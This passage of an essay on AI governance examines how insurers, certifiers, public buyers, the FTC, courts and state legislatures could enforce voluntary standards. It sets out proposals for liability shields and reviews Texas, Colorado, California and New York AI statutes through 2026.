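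The lawyers knew of only one policy designed for the field, which Lexington Insurance introduced in 2010. According to Insurance Journal (2010), it came with advice on assessing a company's risk management, so it was fairly close to what Marchant had in mind. But its recall coverage was capped at $100,000, and the lawyers doubted that larger companies would want it. Some insurers may well have imposed conditions privately, but that would support a much weaker claim than "a huge impact".

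It also matters whether an insurer sets a condition or refuses coverage outright. With a condition, the hiring company can regain coverage by running the test. A blanket exclusion denies coverage both to that company and to a competitor that tests everything. Both must then bear their own losses, which may make them more careful, but the insurer no longer checks anyone's code.

Both approaches now exist in the AI insurance market. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to audits against a standard it wrote itself, which is much closer to Marchant's proposal. Insurers will find that approach easier to follow once they have enough claims data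 to tell whether audited systems cause fewer losses. Until then exclusion is the simpler choice, as it was for Continental Western.

**Business partners and certifiers.** A bank that uses the hiring software could require the company to hold a certificate showing that it follows its code of conduct. The bank has a motive to do so because applicants may sue it too, and the company would not want to lose a large customer. Suppliers can also apply pressure. As a regulatory lawyer, Marchant saw companies that feared misuse of their products impose soft law on the businesses they dealt with, and he suggested that AI developers do the same to their users. A developer whose model runs inside the hiring software could cut off access, though it would lose the revenue.

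Few customers can inspect a model, so they depend on the certifier. Certifiers usually get their fees from the companies they examine, so they may be reluctant to fail them. They may also check only that a company has a testing procedure, not whether anyone follows it. Certification under the ISO environmental standard that Coglianese studied likewise covers a company's management system, and a company with an orderly system can still pollute.

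**Public buyers.** Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which came out of the Arizona State project, includes an article on procurement by Lavi Ben Dor and Coglianese. A state government that wants the software for its own hiring could write the bias test into the contract and reserve the right to see the results. The test would then be mandatory for that supplier, since the state could withhold payment or sue. Procurement is therefore one of the strongest tools on the list, but it works only on companies that want government business, and only if the agency employs someone who can understand the results.

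The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then fails to honor it, because a false promise to consumers or customers may be a deceptive practice. The FTC would be enforcing the statute against deception, so it could act even if the company had no legal duty to test for bias. In this case the company publicly made a specific promise and broke it, so the FTC would have a plausible claim.

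A company can avoid this risk by promising less. If the company had only said in its code that it "values fairness", the FTC would have had almost nothing to prove false, and without a code there would have been no promise to break. This kind of enforcement punishes the clearest commitments and may encourage the vague ones that Marchant complains about. Insurers or customers could offset that by insisting on specific wording.

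The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly concerned claims about what a product can do. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing had put the figure at 53%. A claim like that is much easier to disprove than a promise to develop AI responsibly. The FTC's willingness to act also changes with the government. In December 2025 it set aside its year-old order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told it to review earlier AI cases.

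In the example, almost everyone on the list has some power over the company, but hardly anyone outside it knows about the skipped test. If an employee tells a reporter, then within days the bank asks questions, the insurer reconsiders the renewal, and the FTC has a reason to open an investigation. Soft Law 2.0 would therefore depend heavily on audits, access to test results and protection for employees who speak up. Store inspections served this purpose for video games, but there is no equally cheap way to find out whether a company has tested its software properly.

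### The coordinating committee

Enforcers also have to know which code to enforce. Marchant told Carnegie Council that a nanotechnology company might face about eight risk management standards, and that AI companies had hundreds of programs to choose from. If the bank, the insurer and the state each pick a different code, the hiring company could spend more on paperwork than on testing, or choose the easiest code.

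Marchant and Wallach had proposed a remedy in 2015, in an article for Issues in Science and Technology. Their Governance Coordinating Committee would write no rules of its own. Marchant compared it to an orchestra conductor who keeps the players aware of one another. By 2019 they had given it seven functions:

1. Collect all significant governance programs and proposals in one place.
2. Look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions among them.
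3. Warn of new problems that no program covers.
4. Score programs on their metrics and on how well they meet their stated goals.
5. Give interested groups a place to meet and produce recommendations.
6. Serve as a trusted source of information for the press and the public.
7. Bring parties together to negotiate solutions to specific problems.

Marchant left open the committee's funding, staffing and charter, and how it would earn and keep a reputation as an "honest broker". Some of its functions make that reputation harder to earn and keep. A committee that publishes low scores for industry programs may find it hard to raise money from industry or to get the same companies to meet with it afterward. One that depends on a single government would have trouble speaking for other governments.

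The committee would also have no authority, and standards bodies could ignore its advice about overlap just as companies can ignore a code, so it would need its own incentives. Insurers and public buyers could supply some by agreeing to recognize only the programs it rated well, but that would make the coordinator more like a regulator and give everyone more reason to fight over its membership.

In early 2019 Marchant reported that people were planning an international conference to discuss and possibly create a global committee for AI. No body with all seven functions appears to have resulted. Others have since taken on parts of the first function, including the researchers behind the AGORA archive and the International Telecommunication Union, which has a shared database of standards. Compiling a list takes money and patience but doesn't require anyone's consent. Scoring programs and persuading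 rival organizations to merge their rules are harder, but a company facing eight standards would need that work most.

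## Private standards, liability shields and AI statutes, 2023 to 2026

Marchant's recent work concentrates on how courts indirectly enforce private standards from bodies such as ISO and the engineering society IEEE. When a product injures someone, the lawyers on each side cite whichever standard helps their case, and the judge and jury decide how much weight to give it, so courts don't need a coordinating committee to choose a standard for them.

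### How a voluntary standard enters a damages case

Marchant's *Swords and Shields* (2025) reviews several decades of American cases. Most states let both sides use private standards, but what a standard helps to prove depends on the claim.

A negligence claim depends on whether the firm met the standard of care, which is the care a reasonable firm would have taken. Engineers' written standards are evidence of what reasonable firms do. In 2012 a federal court in Florida let a plaintiff hurt in a walkway accident on a cruise ship argue that the cruise line had not followed industry guidelines. The court said such guidelines were admissible but not conclusive.

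A design defect claim concerns the product itself. Depending on the state, the jury decides whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm or whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. In a 2011 New Jersey case, the court found that a staircase's failure to meet a voluntary standard was enough evidence of a defect for a jury to consider.

Pennsylvania is the exception. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a manufacturer cannot defend against a strict liability claim by showing that it met an industry standard, because that is evidence about the manufacturer, not the product. A defense lawyer quoted by Marchant says plaintiffs there can still cite a standard that the manufacturer failed to meet.

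Punitive damages punish a defendant for recklessness or worse, on top of any compensation. Compliance helps a manufacturer most against these damages, since a firm that followed its profession's safety rules is hard to portray as reckless. Marchant reports that most states treat compliance as a presumptive defense. Courts have made exceptions for manufacturers that resisted a safer design to save money, or that knew of a remaining danger and failed to fix it or warn people.

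Joshua Kalanic and colleagues at Marchant's center examined the same question for AI in 2021. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc reports that the group found many states allow standards as evidence because standards help show whether a design was reasonable.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), however, surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive. Noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Their sample was fairly small, and they used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article, but the finding fits Marchant's cases. It also fits an old principle that an industry cannot define its own legal duty. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat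 owners liable for lacking working radios, although carrying them was not yet the general custom.

Fryc therefore goes too far in suggesting that following widely adopted standards can be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases over AI. Fryc also writes that courts already use the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to define reasonable care, but the decisions cited date from 2000 and 2012 and concern a school district and a cruise line. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) likewise argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law, which is true only in the sense that a lawyer can present them to a jury.

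### A crash, with and without the standard

Marchant chose autonomous vehicles as his case study because they have detailed private standards but no federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has said that writing such standards may be premature, and by law its standards must rest on objective, repeatable tests. Marchant argues that a manufacturer could easily design a car to pass a fixed test, but that the real danger lies in situations nobody anticipated.

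UL 4600, a private standard that Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020 and revised in 2022, requires a vehicle's developer to write a safety case. The developer must identify the hazards, argue that the vehicle handles them, and support that argument with test results and analysis. Another private standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise even when every component works as designed. A third, from IEEE, describes the behavior that a car's designers should expect from other road users.

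Marchant wants courts to treat compliance with private standards as a partial shield for the manufacturer, and noncompliance as a partial sword for the injured person. Ronen Avraham, who reviewed Marchant's article for Jotwell, describes both as "presumptive but rebuttable" evidence. Marchant's word "partial" is less precise, and the difference could decide a close case, because a presumption requires the other side to disprove it, while a jury can give ordinary evidence as little weight as it likes.

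Suppose a driverless taxi runs over a cyclist who has fallen on a wet road at night, because its software mistook her for debris.

If the manufacturer followed UL 4600, its safety case covers people lying in the road, and it can show the jury its tests. The injured woman's lawyer can reply that the company tested only on dry roads, or that the standard is out of date. The jury might still award her medical costs and lost earnings, but punitive damages are unlikely. They become a real possibility if her lawyer finds emails showing that engineers reported similar near misses and managers did nothing.

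If the manufacturer never wrote a safety case, the plaintiff's expert can explain that the standard would have required the company to analyze the kind of hazard involved in the crash. The company can answer that it used a better method, or that more analysis would not have prevented the crash. The jury may add punitive damages if it believes the company skipped the work to save money.

Marchant reports that no manufacturer had publicly committed to any of these standards when he wrote, although experts from the manufacturers had helped write them. He hopes that legal protection would persuade manufacturers to commit, but courts give less weight to a standard that an industry has not generally accepted. In 2005 a federal appeals court said that a jury could consider one company's compliance only after finding that the standards represented industry custom. Manufacturers may therefore wait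 to comply until courts reward it, which would leave courts without the evidence of general acceptance they look for.

A company also takes a risk by publicly committing to a standard, because missing part of it would give a plaintiff a better case. Nobody certifies compliance with these standards, so jurors would have to decide between rival experts. Marchant thinks certification might help, but he leaves open what a court should do about a manufacturer that follows only three of the five main standards.

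### How strong a shield

Marchant and Jordan Buckwald addressed the idea to state legislatures in a later article, *Private Standards as Liability Shields*. Under their proposal, a state would offer protection from liability when an AI system meets a recognized standard that covers risk management comprehensively. They argue that this would protect citizens without subjecting companies to different rules in every state.

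Marchant had already asked legislatures in 2025 to recognize private standards in lawsuits, but he addressed most of that article to courts. The new proposal relies mainly on legislation and covers AI in general. Marchant and Buckwald start from a political obstacle, a federal government that is not regulating AI and is threatening to preempt, or override, the laws of states that do and to restrict their funding. A state that fears losing federal money might still be able to write a rule in time, so this argument depends much less on the pacing problem than Marchant's earlier ones did.

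The choice of standard matters as well. UL 4600 calls for evidence about a particular vehicle, while a risk management standard, like ISO's environmental one, mostly covers an organization's procedures. A company could follow every procedure and still release a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Marchant chairs the IEEE working group for a standard on how organizations govern AI, so he knows this kind of standard well and has some stake in its success.

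In their abstract, Marchant and Buckwald call the protection simply a "liability shield", a term that could describe very different rules. If the shield blocks only punitive damages, a person harmed by the chatbot can still recover medical costs. If it creates a presumption of reasonable care, that person has to overcome it. If it gives complete immunity, that person recovers nothing from the developer, however careless the developer was.

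In Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, AI policy writer Dean Ball proposes that a state license private bodies that have technical credibility and independence from industry. Developers could volunteer for certification by one of these bodies, which would audit them once a year. Certified developers would be protected from all tort liability in that state. Ball has also set out a narrower version, which would protect them only from liability for harm caused by users' misuse.

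Ball's plan requires more checking than Marchant's 2025 proposal, which accepts existing standards bodies as they are, but it also eliminates jury trials. If an auditor approves a developer in January and the developer releases a dangerous model in March, no court would hear the victims' claims against the developer.

Avraham once proposed complete immunity for doctors who follow approved guidelines, with liability for dangerous advice falling on whoever wrote them. He is more wary of giving manufacturers full immunity for following standards they helped write. Representative Sam Liccardo has suggested a federal shield under which the Commerce Department's AI standards center would define the best safety practices for each category of risk. A model that met them would gain protection from state-law liability for that category only.

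A shield is hardest to justify for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. With cars, anyone with the data can compare injuries per mile. Marchant cites an analysis by the insurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars than for human drivers. General-purpose models have no such simple metric. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that developers' secrecy makes it difficult or impossible to tell whether the safety measures they report reduce the main risks.

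Hurwitz and Lu add that AI standards have appeared unusually early, before engineers had settled practices or much experience of accidents, so they doubt that courts will treat the standards as safe harbors. A legislature could order courts to do so, but it would be rewarding procedures before anyone knows how well they prevent harm. Ramakrishnan, who calls advance regulation of AI models "anemic", defends negligence law, with qualifications, as the main way for courts to govern them. A complete liability shield would weaken negligence law while there is little other regulation in place.

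### What the states enacted

Several states have written voluntary standards into their AI laws, but the main examples do not protect a company from an injured person's lawsuit.

| Law | What it does with voluntary standards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (2025) | Makes them part of a defense against state penalties | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado (2024) | Required some companies to follow them and made them part of a defense against the state | Replaced by the 2026 law |
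| Colorado (2026) | Does not mention them in its duties on notice, records and human review | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| California (2025) | Requires frontier developers to disclose whether and how far they use them | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (2025) | Requires frontier developers to disclose how they handle them | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage suicide. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the company cannot fix.

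A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through outside feedback, through testing or by following state guidelines. Discovery through an internal review counts only if the company also substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. This clause therefore does not protect a company that follows NIST's profile but learns of a violation from the attorney general's letter. The clause covers only the state's penalty suits. If a Texan sues over an injury, how much NIST's framework counts depends on ordinary tort law.

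Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, which Fryc describes as following the Texas approach, would go much further by offering a safe harbor from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system and give the state attorney general a data sheet covering foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial testing. These bills are much closer than the Texas approach to what Marchant and Buckwald propose.

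Colorado tried the most ambitious approach and then abandoned it. Fryc explains that the state's original law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required companies that used "high-risk" AI systems to adopt a risk management program in line with NIST's framework, ISO's AI management standard or a recognized equivalent. The law also offered a defense in suits by the attorney general. To use that defense, a company had to discover and cure the violation as well as comply with the named frameworks, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Texas's clause does not require a cure, and it requires compliance with a framework only if the company found the violation through an internal review.

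Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires a landlord or employer to tell people when software materially influences a decision about them. After an unfavorable decision, the landlord or employer must explain the software's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. The state's working group had already dropped the references to outside standards from its proposed revision, according to Fryc.

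California and New York require less. Fryc's description of California's law suggests that a developer could comply with this part by disclosing that it follows no standard. Still, investigators and plaintiffs' lawyers can compare a published statement with the company's conduct. Montana's narrower requirement is that companies deploying AI in critical infrastructure have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account.

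### Who writes the standards

Companies have more to gain from controlling a standard when it carries legal weight. Industry experts dominate most technical committees, and a manufacturer that helps write a weak standard could later use it as a shield against liability. Marchant replies that most of these experts want to advance safety rather than help their employers win future lawsuits. The committees also admit academics, officials and advocacy groups, and they generally work by consensus. If a standard still favors industry, the plaintiff's lawyer can point that out to the jury.

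That last safeguard works for a partial shield but disappears under complete immunity. Courts can also undermine the other safeguards. In a 2003 Wisconsin case, a court upheld the exclusion of a ladder standard, reasoning that it was not evidence of industry custom because people from outside the industry had sat on the committee. Marchant calls this decision "surely wrong-headed", since it punishes a committee for seeking balance.

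Marchant offers less of a solution to competing standards. He writes that the standards for autonomous vehicles mostly complement each other, but that in other fields a court might have to choose between the most popular standard and the strictest. Copyright is a smaller obstacle. Standards bodies charge for their texts, often a couple of hundred dollars a copy, and Marchant suggests that whoever relies on a standard in court should buy copies for the jury. That would give jurors access, but residents who want to know what rules a driverless taxi follows would still have to pay.

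Hadfield and Clark object that private rule-making has a democratic deficit because the rule-makers do not answer to the public. They would have governments set the goals and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Open committees only partly answer the objection, since voters still cannot remove the members. A legislature can supply some legitimacy by choosing which standards count. But the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document and to other recognized frameworks that it does not name, so those who write these documents can change what the defense requires without another vote by the legislature.

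Mueller and Yoo's *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2026) defends private standards as the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach, citing the success of standards in earlier digital technologies. Marchant's account gives a reason for caution about that comparison. Companies adopt compatibility standards because a product that cannot connect to others is hard to sell. A safety standard costs money and creates legal responsibility, so companies need a further incentive to adopt it, and autonomous vehicle makers had not yet found any incentive sufficient.

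### Regulation since the 2019 forecast

In 2019, Marchant forecast that there would be no comprehensive AI regulation for some time. He was wrong about the European Union, but the EU's AI Act relies heavily on standards. Under Article 40, which Hurwitz and Lu quote, a high-risk system that conforms to harmonized standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. European standards bodies write the standards at the European Commission's request. This supports Marchant's view that legislators cannot write all the technical detail. It also shows that a legislature can impose a duty before soft law matures and leave the detail to standards bodies.

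The forecast has been more accurate in the United States, where even the state laws on disclosure are narrow. The speed of lawmaking does not fully explain this, since Colorado passed a broad law less than two years after ChatGPT appeared and its legislators later chose a narrower one.

*Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that soft law will be a primary mechanism of American AI governance in the near term, mostly because Congress is slow and factional, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, and AI policy changes with each president. The article favors industry bodies that can audit their members and punish them for breaking the rules. Its main legal concern is antitrust law, since competitors who agree on common rules and shut out those who refuse may look like a cartel.
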